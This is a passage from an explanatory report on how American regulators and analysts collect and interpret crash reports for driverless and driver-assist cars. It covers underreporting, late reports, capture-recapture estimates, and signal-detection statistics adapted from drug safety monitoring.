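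NHTSA is instead working on rules for how driverless vehicles should behave. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that the agency would first seek comments on the abilities such vehicles need and on tests to measure them, and that it hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends. A test could show whether a vehicle stops for a school bus when tested. But without a count of failures on the road, NHTSA would not know whether a later software release had lost that ability.

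### California's separate reports

California began collecting crash reports before the federal government did. Since 2014, it has required companies testing self-driving vehicles on its public roads to report any crash that causes a death, an injury or property damage of any amount. Companies must file the report, form OL 316, within ten days. Because there is no minimum damage, the state's reports can include the low-speed bumps that NHTSA stopped collecting in 2025. California's records might therefore be more useful to a researcher looking for a robotaxi software release that brakes for no reason, although they cover only one state.

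Companies testing in California have also filed yearly reports on disengagements, when a test vehicle left automated mode because the technology failed or the driver needed to take over. These reports include mileage, which the federal order does not require. But companies have used different standards for which takeovers to count, and testing on easy roads produces fewer disengagements. Neither kind of California report covers Tesla's FSD in customers' cars, because the state's testing rules do not apply to Level 2 systems.

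The state has since begun to address failures other than crashes. Since July 2026, a law passed in 2024 has allowed police to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Officers previously had no driver to ticket. The notices could provide a record of illegal turns and blocked roads, though their number will depend partly on how many officers are watching. In 2025, the state's motor vehicle department also proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of system failures, and collecting data on hard braking and stalled vehicles.

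NHTSA says its policy aims to replace "an onerous patchwork of State laws", and it encourages states to align their crash reports with the federal ones. A common format would make the data easier to combine. But if states also adopted the federal rules for which crashes must be reported, the country would lose its main public record of the smallest crashes.

### Where the renewal and the permanent rule stand

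The third amended order runs for three years from April 2025, so it is still within its term in December 2026. The renewal that NHTSA sought in 2026 is for a separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The act requires a federal agency to get permission from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect information of this kind, and nobody has to answer a request that lacks a valid OMB number.

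OMB last approved the collection of the order's reports in March 2023, for three years. In March 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on an extension and received 14, most of them supportive. In its second notice, on 26 May, the agency asked for a "reinstatement" of a previously approved collection, which suggests that the old approval had lapsed. It requested another three years with the order unchanged and opened a final 30 days for comments to OMB.

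The plan for a permanent rule has moved more slowly. NHTSA can amend or withdraw a general order fairly quickly, but to change a regulation it normally has to publish a proposal and take public comment. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* reported, when the one-day deadline still applied, that the agency would publish a proposal that November. In May 2026 NHTSA was still only planning one. It said it would use the process to reconsider the 30-second window, which it had kept both to allow for handovers and confused drivers and to keep new reports comparable with old ones. The rulemaking would also be a good time to reopen the arguments about mileage and withheld versions.

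### The order beside the drug and vaccine systems

NHTSA often learns of a serious crash sooner than the FDA learns of a serious drug reaction, and the vehicles in its reports can record their own use. But the FDA can check a suspected problem using its Sentinel system, while NHTSA has to request mileage data from the company under suspicion in each investigation.

| | Standing General Order | FAERS (AEMS since March 2026) | VAERS | Sentinel |
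|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Named companies must report crashes that meet the triggers | Drug companies must report; patients and doctors may | Health-care providers must report certain events; anyone may report others | No reports; analysts search existing health records |
| Exposure | No mileage | No count of people who took the drug | No count of people vaccinated | Number of patients and their time on each drug |
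| Product version | Software version, which companies can ask to withhold | Lot number, if the reporter knows it | Lot number, if the reporter knows it | Usually the product, but not the lot |
| Duplicates | Fewer since June 2025, but updates and some double reports remain | Common, because a patient, a doctor and a company may all report one case | Possible for the same reason | A patient who changes insurer may appear twice |
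| Public access | Monthly files, with some fields withheld | Individual reports, published as they arrive | Individual reports, without patients' names | Study results, but not patients' records |
| Speed | Five days after notice for serious crashes; the middle of the next month for others | 15 days for serious, unexpected events; quarterly or yearly for others | Depends on when someone reports | Slower, because insurers must first process the bills |

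## Estimating how many incidents are missing

Drug and crash databases both suffer from underreporting, which is the share of incidents meeting a database's definition that never reach it. An analyst who knows that share can correct for it, and one who knows only that it has stayed the same can still compare two software releases. But if reporting falls when the software changes, a more dangerous release can look safer than the one before it.

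### How much goes unreported in medicine

The usual estimate for drugs comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers in those studies had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a local, regional or national reporting system. The median underreporting rate was 94%.

Serious drug reactions were sometimes more likely to be reported. In five studies of general practice, the median share that went unreported was 80% for serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In five hospital studies, however, the median was 95% even for serious reactions. Another 19 studies each looked at a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, and the median across them was 85%.

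The studies differ too much to justify multiplying a database's count by 17, as a 6% reporting rate would imply. In the middle half of their estimates, 82% to 98% of reactions went unreported, so 60 reports could represent about 330 reactions or 3,000.

A more recent review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, describes equally large differences in reporting rates for severe reactions. Over six years, Canadian hospitals had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin comes away in sheets, and only 4% reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions to drugs.

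A fleet developer therefore can't use medicine's 94% figure, but it can use the same method of watching a small group closely and comparing the result with ordinary reports. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) did this for two eye medicines. It compared the reactions people reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions found per 10,000 doses in a study that actively followed patients.

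A developer could pick 1,000 cars at random and have staff review everything their cameras recorded for a month. If the reviewers found 20 kerb strikes per million miles, and the rest of the fleet reported 5, about a quarter of kerb strikes normally reach the database. The sample has to be random, because owners who volunteer may drive differently. Continuous recording needs the owners' consent and a lot of storage, so the method is more practical for a robotaxi operator than for a carmaker.

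### Why people do not report

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that found underreporting to be strongly related to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a reaction. Some health professionals also fail to report because they are busy, doubt that the drug was responsible, or assume that the regulator already knows.

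Drivers have all of these reasons not to report an incident, and someone who crashed while supervising a Level 2 system may also have to admit that they were looking at their phone. A driver who took over in time to avoid a crash has little reason to fill in a form.

Publicity can change the number of reports about a product much faster than the product's safety can change. In 2007 a manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients of a thyroid tablet sold in New Zealand but kept the active ingredient the same. The country's regulator had received 14 reports about the old tablet in 30 years. After heavy press coverage of patients' complaints, it received more than 1,400 about the new one in 18 months. Some patients may have reacted to the new formula, but a change in safety can't plausibly explain most of an increase that large.

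The number of reports also depends on how new a drug is. Doctors watch a new drug more closely, and reports about some drugs peak around the second year of sales and then decline even though patients keep taking them. Researchers call this the Weber effect, though later work on American reports found it in only some drugs. Reports can also increase because the reporting system is growing. In Ghana, they rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018 (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*), which is probably too large an increase to be explained by more harmful medicines alone.

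A new software release attracts the same kind of attention. Enthusiasts install it first, film it and post the mistakes, and then lose interest. It is therefore fairer to compare a release's first 30 days with the previous release's first 30 days than with its last 30. A recall can have a similar effect because people start looking for the fault. After Waymo's school-bus recall, for example, school districts and journalists had more reason to look for violations, so later counts might include cases that nobody would have noticed a year earlier.

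### Crashes that human drivers do not report

Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. A 2023 report by Blincoe and colleagues, cited by Teoh and colleagues, found that more than half of American crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with injuries, were not reported to police. Some of the minor crashes may have fallen below the legal threshold for reporting.

Uneven reporting makes a well-instrumented fleet look worse than it is. Suppose robotaxis and human drivers both have 8 crashes per million miles. If the robotaxi company reports all of its crashes and the police hear about half of the human drivers' crashes, the public figures will be 8 for robotaxis and about 4 for human drivers.

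Researchers can add an estimate of unreported crashes to the total for human drivers, but this assumes that those crashes resemble the small bumps in robotaxi reports. They can also count only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those that set off an airbag, which leaves far fewer to analyse. The IIHS study instead kept only the robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. An analyst who uses its figures should not also double the human crash rate, because that would correct for underreporting twice.

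### How a connected car's crash goes missing

Crash reports that a car transmits automatically don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but NHTSA's Autopilot investigation showed that a lost connection or a broken antenna can stop them. The Office of Senator Markey points out that Tesla acknowledges this problem on its safety page. Telemetry may therefore be missing some of the worst crashes in particular, which are the ones police and journalists are least likely to overlook.

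Incidents can also go uncounted when the data arrive but nobody recognises what they show. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA wrote that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to underreporting of the relevant crashes for part of the period.

Other reports arrive very late. On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's compliance with the Standing General Order. The agency's notice, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), lists 123 reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla had to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning about them. It filed many of the reports in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis. Engadget's *Feds investigate Tesla over inaccurate autopilot and FSD crash reports* notes that Tesla's cars automatically send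 data about a collision within minutes.

Tesla told the agency that the delays came from a problem with its data collection and that it had since fixed the problem. In follow-up questions that October, NHTSA asked about possible causes: failures in the flow of vehicle data, outages in the software that searches it, and communication modules in the cars that may not have worked as designed (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025)). The agency understood that Tesla had found data sets that were not feeding into its crash reports and had begun working through the backlog. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency had learned about from a newspaper article.

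A technical fault could plausibly explain late reports, especially a batch filed together. But it would not excuse Tesla from reporting a crash it learned about some other way, such as from a lawsuit. NHTSA therefore asked for the date Tesla first learned of each crash.

The public may never see Tesla's full answers. In November 2025 the company asked NHTSA to keep the parts it had marked confidential "in perpetuity", arguing that they would show competitors how it finds and investigates incidents (Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025)). The marked material includes vehicle identification numbers, which NHTSA has good reason to protect. But researchers would need the dates of the outages to tell which months of crash data are incomplete. *NHTSA Ends 15-Month Tesla Smart Summon Probe*, a blog post by the parts seller TParts, says the inquiry was still open in April 2026. Its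 status since then is unclear.

### Correcting for late reports

Late reports make the newest release look safer than it is. Suppose half of all crashes reach the database within a month and nearly all of them within a year. The old release's first month was a year ago, and the database now has 70 crashes from it. The new release has just finished its first month and has 40. The analyst should expect that count to grow to about 80, because only about half of the crashes have been reported. If the fleet drove the same distance in both months, the new release has the higher crash rate.

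This correction works only if reporting delays stay the same. If the company repairs its data collection and 80% of crash reports now arrive within a month, the same 40 reports imply a final total of 50. A developer should therefore publish the date of each crash, the date it learned of the crash and the date it filed the report. Analysts should group crashes by the date they happened, because a batch of late reports would otherwise look like a sudden rise in crashes.

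### Reports that leave out the main fact

A report can also be on time but omit the most important facts. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, throwing the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash the next day, as the order then required, and filed the ten-day update on 11 October. Neither report mentioned the dragging. Cruise first included it in a report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement the two sides signed in September 2024. NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both earlier reports.

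Before filing its first report, Cruise gave NHTSA a video of the whole event, and NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching that video. A researcher with only the public narrative would have counted the crash correctly but misunderstood it. The report described a collision that another driver caused and the robotaxi could not avoid, but the failure that most needed fixing was the car's decision to move off with a person underneath it.

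Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. It also amended its reports on four other crashes, all at low speed and without severe injuries, to add details about what the automation had done. Drug regulators have faced the same problem. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases of companies disguising the nature of the reactions they reported.

The settlement also required Cruise to give NHTSA much of the information that the Standing General Order lacks. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report its mileage and number of vehicles in each postal area, and whether the vehicles had a safety driver. It also had to summarise important software updates and list known traffic violations, including those that police had not ticketed. NHTSA can evidently get this information from a company when it has enough leverage. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December, so there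 was little time to learn how useful the arrangement was.

Companies can also withhold facts legally. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 crash reports. Tesla withholds the narrative in 99.9% of its reports and the software version in nearly all of them, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their narratives. Lambert is identifying some of the fatal Tesla crashes by matching the city, vehicle and time in each report with local news stories.

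### Estimating the missing number from two lists

Capture-recapture, which biologists have long used to estimate the number of fish in a lake, also works with two lists of crashes. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and then catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch estimates the share of the population they caught the first time.

Suppose a developer uses telemetry to find 80 crashes in a city, and police and insurance records together contain 50. An analyst compares times and places and finds that 30 crashes are on both lists.

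| | In police or insurance records | Not in those records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by telemetry | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Missed by telemetry | 20 | ? | ? |
| Total | 50 | ? | ? |

The two lists contain 100 different crashes (30 + 50 + 20). To estimate how many are on neither list, the analyst treats the 50 police and insurance crashes as a test of the telemetry. It found 30 of them, or 60%. If it found 60% of all crashes, then its 80 crashes are 60% of the true total:

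estimated total = 80 × 50 / 30 ≈ 133

About 33 crashes are therefore missing from both lists. Because the counts are small, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of crashes is wide, roughly 110 to 155, even when it accounts only for chance.

The calculation works only if both lists cover the same kind of crash in the same place and period, and the analyst correctly identifies which crashes appear on both. If the analyst missed 5 of the 30 matches because details were missing, the estimate would rise to 80 × 50 / 25 = 160. Withholding crash details therefore makes it harder for outsiders to estimate how many crashes are missing and to understand the ones on record.

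The method also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a crash's chance of being on the other. This is often untrue, because a severe crash is likely both to trigger the car's sensors and to bring the police. In this invented example, there are 100 severe crashes and 100 minor ones.

| | True number | Telemetry finds | Police and insurers find | On both lists | Estimate |
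|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 90 | 80 | 72 | 90 × 80 / 72 = 100 |
| Minor | 100 | 30 | 10 | 3 | 30 × 10 / 3 = 100 |
| All together | 200 | 120 | 90 | 75 | 120 × 90 / 75 = 144 |

Pooling all the crashes gives an estimate of 144, which is 56 too low. The severe crashes produce a large overlap between the lists, which makes the telemetry look better at finding crashes in general than it is. Estimating each group separately gives the right answer, so analysts should group crashes by severity, and preferably also by place and type of car. This works only if the lists are independent within each group.

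Dependence can also make the estimate of missing crashes too high. This happens if violent crashes often destroy the transmitter but always bring the police, because too few crashes then appear in both sets of records.

A crash can also end up on one list because it was on the other. Some of the late reports in the Tesla inquiry list the NTSB or an emailed request for data as their source, so someone outside the company's automatic system had prompted them. If a developer adds a crash to its list because an investigator called, the overlap no longer measures how well the telemetry works. The developer should mark which crashes its system found unprompted and use only those in the estimate.

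An analyst can't tell from two lists alone how dependent they are, but can test how much dependence would change the estimate. In the first example, independence implies 33 crashes on neither list (50 × 20 / 30). If being on one list doubled the odds of being on the other, that number would double to 67, for a total of 167. If it halved the odds, the total would be about 117. Reporting a range of 117 to 167 is more honest than reporting 133 alone. A third list, such as ambulance records, would help show which lists tend to contain the same crashes. The method can't count crashes that have no chance of appearing on any list, such as a scrape in a car with no signal whose owner tells nobody.

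### When reporting changes between releases

A developer comparing two releases may not need to know the true number of incidents. If only 6% of incidents from each release reach the database, and the true number rises from 1,000 to 1,400, the recorded number will rise from about 60 to 84. Both numbers increase by 40%, so the comparison is still correct.

Much better reporting can give the wrong answer if it changes. Suppose the old release has 10 crashes and the new one has 14 over the same mileage, but reporting falls from 80% to 50%. The database will then show 8 crashes for the old release and 7 for the new one. The true number rose by 40%, while the recorded number fell by 12.5%. In general:

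recorded change = true change × change in reporting

Here, each change is the new value divided by the old one, so 0.875 = 1.4 × 0.625.

A new release of a fleet-trained system is especially likely to change reporting, because an update can alter both how the car drives and what it records. It might change the triggers that save clips or introduce a fault in the crash detector. It might also arrive with a new generation of cars whose communication modules work less well.

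### How much reporting would have to change

An analyst who doesn't know the reporting rates can still calculate how much they would have to change to overturn a finding. If the true crash rate stayed the same, the recorded rate would change in proportion to the reporting rate.

| Recorded crash rate | What would have to happen if the true rate had not changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20% | Reporting falls by 20% | From 90% of crashes to 72% |
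| Falls by 50% | Reporting falls by 50% | From 90% to 45% |
| Rises by 30% | Reporting rises by 30% | From 60% to 78% |
| Rises by 30%, with 90% of crashes already reported | Reporting rises by 30% | Impossible, because it would reach 117% |

A larger change in reporting than the one in the table would reverse the finding. The last row shows an advantage of good reporting. When a database already contains nearly every crash, better reporting can't explain a large rise, so the developer has to take the rise seriously.

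For example, Tesla reported a 20% improvement in FSD's rate of major collisions between 2024 and 2025. A 20% fall in the share of collisions that its telemetry captured could explain all of that improvement. That would be a large drop for a system that normally works, but Tesla has acknowledged a fault in the data collection behind its crash reports. Outsiders would need to know whether that fault also affected its safety statistics, and in which months.

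This calculation treats the recorded change as exact. When crashes are few, the analyst should repeat it with the end of the confidence interval closest to no change. If the recorded rate fell by 20%, with an interval from 2% to 35%, a 2% fall in reporting would make the result inconclusive.

The developer can then check for such a change by looking up police-recorded crashes for each release and counting how many the telemetry found. In the example where the crashes recorded by telemetry fell from 8 to 7, suppose the telemetry had found 32 of 40 police-recorded crashes (80%) on the old release and 20 of 40 (50%) on the new one. The corrected totals would be 8 / 0.8 = 10 and 7 / 0.5 = 14. With only 40 crashes to check, the true share for the new release could be between about 35% and 65%, which puts its corrected total between about 11 and 20. That range leaves out the uncertainty in the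 7 recorded crashes, but it is enough to show that the apparent improvement is unreliable.

Police records can take months to arrive. In the meantime, the developer can have a random sample of cars on each release send a weekly test crash message, and count how many reach the database. A drop after an update would reveal a broken connection within days, but the test wouldn't reveal a crash detector that had stopped recognising collisions with pedestrians.

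## Finding signals when the amount of use is unknown

Crash reports without mileage can't give a crash rate, and drug regulators have the same problem with spontaneous reports. They usually rely on disproportionality analysis, which tests whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports. The method can identify a release with an odd pattern of crashes, but it can't show that the release is more dangerous overall.

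### The two-by-two table

Suppose a database contains 60 crash reports for a new release and 800 for all other releases. The car hit a stationary object, such as a parked car or a barrier, in 12 of the 60 reports and 40 of the 800.

| | Strikes on stationary objects | Other crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New release | a = 12 | b = 48 | 60 |
| All other releases | c = 40 | d = 760 | 800 |
| Total | 52 | 808 | N = 860 |

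The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (12 / 60) / (40 / 800) = 20% / 5% = 4.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds, meaning the number of strikes for each crash of another kind:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (12 / 48) / (40 / 760) = 4.75

The two ratios are close when the harm is a small part of every product's reports. They differ here because strikes are a fifth of the new release's reports.

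The 95% confidence interval for the ROR depends mostly on the smallest numbers in the table:

interval = exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)] = 2.3 to 9.6

The information component (IC) starts from an expected count, E. Strikes make up 52 of the 860 reports, or about 6%. If the new release had the same mix of crashes as the whole database, about 6% of its 60 reports would be strikes:

E = (a + b)(a + c) / N = 60 × 52 / 860 ≈ 3.6

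The simplest version of the IC is the base-2 logarithm of a/E. It is 0 when the observed count equals the expected count, 1 when the observed count is twice as high and 2 when the observed count is four times as high. Here the IC is log₂(12 / 3.6), or about 1.7.

### Why some measures shrink small counts

One report where the analyst expected 0.1 gives a ratio of 10, and so do 100 reports where the analyst expected 10. The first could easily be an accident, while the second could not. Analysts therefore often use a version of the IC that adds half a report to both counts, as in *Signals of interstitial lung disease with novel antineoplastic agents in ovarian cancer*:

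IC = log₂[(a + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

This shrinks the ratio for the single report from 10 to 2.5, but the ratio for the 100 reports only to 9.6. In the worked example, the IC falls from 1.7 to 1.6. The same study gives an approximate lower 95% limit:

lower limit = IC − 3.3 × (a + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (a + 0.5)^(−3/2)

The lower limit is about 0.6 for the new release and about −2.5 for the single report, so the single report would not set off an alert.

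The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) learns from the database how much to shrink. Let λ be the true ratio of observed to expected reports for one product and one kind of harm. The method first fits a distribution of λ to every such pair in the database, using a mixture of two gamma distributions (flexible curves for positive numbers). It then updates that distribution with the pair's own count. The EBGM is the geometric mean of λ after the update:

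EBGM = exp{Q[ψ(α₁ + a) − ln(β₁ + E)] + (1 − Q)[ψ(α₂ + a) − ln(β₂ + E)]}

The α and β values describe the two fitted distributions, Q is the updated probability that the pair belongs to the first, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm. The estimate for a pair with few reports stays near the typical value for the database, and it moves toward the pair's own ratio as the number of reports grows.

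One table isn't enough to calculate an EBGM, because the fit uses the whole database. For illustration, if the fit gave a single gamma distribution with α = β = 2 (mean 1), the EBGM for the new release would be exp[ψ(14)] / 5.6, or about 2.4. The unshrunk ratio is 3.3.

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, list the usual alert thresholds.

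| Measure | Usual threshold for an alert | New release | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 4.0, chi-square 19.5 | Yes |
| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1, with at least 3 reports | 4.75, lower limit 2.3 | Yes |
| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | 1.6, lower limit 0.6 | Yes |
| EBGM | Lower limit of the 90% interval at least 2 | 2.4, lower limit 1.5 (illustrative) | No |

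Chi-square measures how far the counts in a table depart from those expected by chance. The EBGM gives no alert here mainly because its threshold is stricter, requiring strong evidence that the ratio is at least 2 rather than above 1. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) advises that the choice of threshold affects performance much more than the choice of measure. A fleet analyst can therefore use the PRR or ROR, which are easier to explain, and focus on choosing the threshold.

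### What a ratio of four means

If the analyst assigned the 860 reports to releases at random, the new release would get 12 or more of the 52 strikes only about once in 10,000 tries. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for this one table, and somebody should read the 12 reports.

The PRR of 4.0 does not mean that the new release is four times as likely to hit a stationary object. The link between reports and risk is easiest to see in the ROR. Dividing all of a release's crashes by its mileage changes a and b by the same factor, so the mileage cancels out:

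ROR = (change in strikes per mile) / (change in other crashes per mile)

Each change here is the new release's rate divided by the other releases' rate. If the other releases drove 200 million miles in total, the same table of reports could arise in very different ways.

| If the new release drove | Its strikes per mile, compared with other releases | Its other crashes per mile, compared with other releases |
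|---|---|---|
| 12.6 million miles | 4.75 times as many | The same |
| 60 million miles | The same | 79% fewer |
| 120 million miles | 50% fewer | 89% fewer |

In the last row, the new release is much safer in every respect and still sets off an alert. This is a particular problem for fleets because developers design releases to fix common failures. A release that prevents most rear-end crashes will increase every other kind's share of the total.

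Cutroneo and colleagues report that studies comparing disproportionality measures with measured risks found only weak to moderate correlations, and only for some kinds of drug reaction. They advise against using the measures to rank drugs by safety. For the same reason, a journalist shouldn't use a PRR to rank carmakers.

Underreporting also cancels out if it affects every kind of crash equally. If the database had missed half of the new release's crashes, the true numbers would be 24 strikes and 96 others, and the ROR would still be 4.75, whereas a crash rate calculated from the database would be half the true rate. But if the release came with a better sensor for low-speed contact with posts, the database would record more strikes and the ROR would rise without any change in the driving.

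### When every kind of crash becomes more common

Disproportionality analysis can't detect a fault that increases all kinds of crash by the same factor. Suppose a release has 60 reports, of which 3 are strikes on stationary objects, the same 5% share as in other releases. If slower braking then triples every kind of crash, the release will have 180 reports, including 9 strikes. The share will still be 5%, and the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) will still be 1.0.

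The European Medicines Agency suggests also tracking the total number of reports about each product, which can reveal a manufacturing fault or a change in how people use a drug. But the total rises with use, so the analyst can't interpret it without knowing at least how many cars were running the release each week.

### Masking by a dominant company

A measure of disproportion depends on the reports in the comparison group. If one company supplies most of those reports, and many of them describe the harm in question, they can hide another product's signal, an effect called masking.

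Suppose the database in the worked example also receives 3,200 reports from a large company, and a quarter of them describe strikes on stationary objects.

| | Reports | Strikes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New release | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Original comparison group | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Large company | 3,200 | 800 | 25% |
| Enlarged comparison group | 4,000 | 840 | 21% |

The PRR falls from 4.0 to 20% / 21%, or 0.95. The alert disappears even though nothing about the new release has changed.

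Maignen, Hauben and Dogné (2017), in *A mathematical framework to quantify the masking effect*, measure this with a masking ratio, which is the measure without the masking product divided by the measure with it. For the PRR:

masking ratio = (1 + 800 / 40) / (1 + 3,200 / 800) = 21 / 5 = 4.2

The large company's reports multiplied the number of strikes in the comparison group by 21 (top line), but the total number of reports by only 5 (bottom line). A masking ratio above 1 means that the company's reports hide the signal, and a ratio below 1 means that they exaggerate it. If only 32 of the company's 3,200 reports had been strikes, the comparison share would have dropped to 1.8% and the PRR would have risen to 11.

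This can delay the discovery of a real harm by years. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from VigiBase, the global drug database. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a well-known cause of rhabdomyolysis (a breakdown of muscle tissue) and account for 43% of reported cases. In 2003 the database had 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis with the antidepressant venlafaxine, fewer than the 23 expected. Without the statin cases, there were 14 reports and only 6 expected, enough for an alert. With the statin cases included, the alert did not appear until 2010.

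Masking this severe seems to be unusual in large drug databases. *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* (Maignen, Hauben and colleagues, 2014) covers almost 50,000 pairs of drugs and reactions. Another product masked about 60% of pairs to some degree in the European regulators' database and 84% in Pfizer's. Important masking was rare and mostly affected reactions with few reports. Still, removing the strongest masking product for each reaction revealed 974 new alerts in the European database, some of them for real harms.

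Crash databases are probably more vulnerable because far fewer companies report to them. Tesla accounts for about 85% of American Level 2 crash reports, by Lambert's count. Waymo and Cruise accounted for most of the more serious Level 3 to 5 crashes that IIHS analysed.

When one company dominates a database, its reports can also mask its own signals in the IC, because they are part of the expected count. If a company supplies 85% of all reports, its observed count can't exceed 1.18 times the expected count (1/0.85), even if every strike in the database involves its cars. Its IC therefore can't exceed about 0.23. The PRR and ROR don't have this limit, because they compare the company only with everyone else.

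The simplest check is to repeat the analysis without each large company in turn. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* used a similar check because the drug methylphenidate supplied 51.3% of the reports in its comparison group. The study repeated the analysis with children's reports about all drugs. Methylphenidate still had no strong signal, which suggested that masking was not the reason.

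Comparing a company's new release with its own earlier releases would avoid masking by other companies. NHTSA can do this, but outsiders can't do it for Tesla, because they rarely see the software version.

### Duplicates and unfair comparisons

Duplicate reports can be enough to produce a signal. Suppose 6 of the new release's 12 strikes are duplicates, perhaps because the company filed its updates as new reports. Removing them leaves 6 strikes among 54 reports. The PRR falls to 2.2, and the lower limits of both the PRR and the ROR drop to just below 1, so neither limit would produce an alert. Serious crashes may have more duplicates because they lead to more updates, which would make serious kinds of crash look more common than they are.

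Duplicates make up a large share of some databases. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* removed about 3.4 million duplicates (16%) from the 21.6 million raw records in the FDA's drug reports. The IIHS researchers also had to remove many from the crash database.

The comparison can also be unfair because the products have different users. Fusaroli and colleagues found 36 reports of stunted growth after polio vaccination in VigiBase, compared with 11 expected from the whole database. But doctors give the vaccine mostly to babies, and growth problems are also noticed at that age. Among children from 28 days to 2 years old, there were 34 reports compared with 31 expected, a difference that chance could explain.

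A release can have the same problem if the developer sends it first to city drivers. Suppose all 60 of the new release's reports come from city streets, but only 150 of the other releases' 800 reports do. Those 150 reports include 30 of the other releases' 40 strikes. The fair comparison is then between 12 strikes in 60 reports and 30 in 150. Both rates are 20%, so the signal disappears.

Splitting the data into subgroups can also reveal a signal. VigiBase had 59 reports of breast cancer with finasteride, a drug men take for an enlarged prostate or hair loss. That was not clearly more than the 47 expected. Among men alone, there were 47 reports when only 1 was expected. The drug's official information now lists male breast cancer, although results from later studies conflict on whether the drug causes it.

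The European Medicines Agency reports that in large international databases, analysing subgroups separately worked better than analysing all the data together, but warns that small databases may not benefit. A crash database with a few hundred reports per year can support perhaps one or two splits, and the most useful are road type and level of automation. Because the reporting rules for minor crashes differ by level, mixing robotaxis with Level 2 cars would make almost any Level 2 release look unusually prone to severe crashes.

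### Many comparisons at once

An analyst who checks 20 releases for 25 kinds of crash has 500 tables. If every release were equally safe and each table had a 2.5% chance of setting off an alert by accident, there would be about 12 false alerts. Requiring at least three reports would remove some of them, but repeating the analysis every month would add more.

Fusaroli and colleagues point out that shrinkage reduces false alerts but doesn't control how many an analyst will get across all the comparisons. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug studies, most of which had not dealt with this problem adequately.

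The worked example is fairly strong even by this standard. A result with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear by chance in at least one of 500 similar tables only about 5% of the time. A result with a probability of 1 in 100 would appear in about five of them, so it would deserve much less attention unless the analyst had chosen that kind of crash in advance.

To limit false alerts, the European Medicines Agency prefers to raise the minimum number of reports rather than the minimum ratio, because a high minimum ratio can exclude real harms when a drug increases their risk only moderately. It also focuses on a list of medically important events. A fleet analyst could similarly focus on a short list of crash types, such as striking a pedestrian or failing to stop at a railway crossing.

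### How well the method finds known drug harms

The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested the PRR on harms that regulators had already recognized. Between September 2003 and March 2007, regulators added 532 adverse reactions to the official information for 191 products. The researchers classed 405 of these as medically important and checked when the PRR would first have produced an alert.

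| Result for the 405 important reactions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PRR alert came before the regulators' usual methods | 217 | 54% |
| PRR alert came later | 79 | 20% |
| No PRR alert during the study | 109 | 27% |

The PRR eventually detected about 73% of the reactions. When it detected a reaction before the usual methods did, it was an average of 2.45 years earlier, which is a large benefit for patients. It also produced 1,561 alerts that needed further evaluation, or 7.2 for every reaction it caught early. Because the PRR missed so many reactions, the study recommended using it alongside the existing methods.

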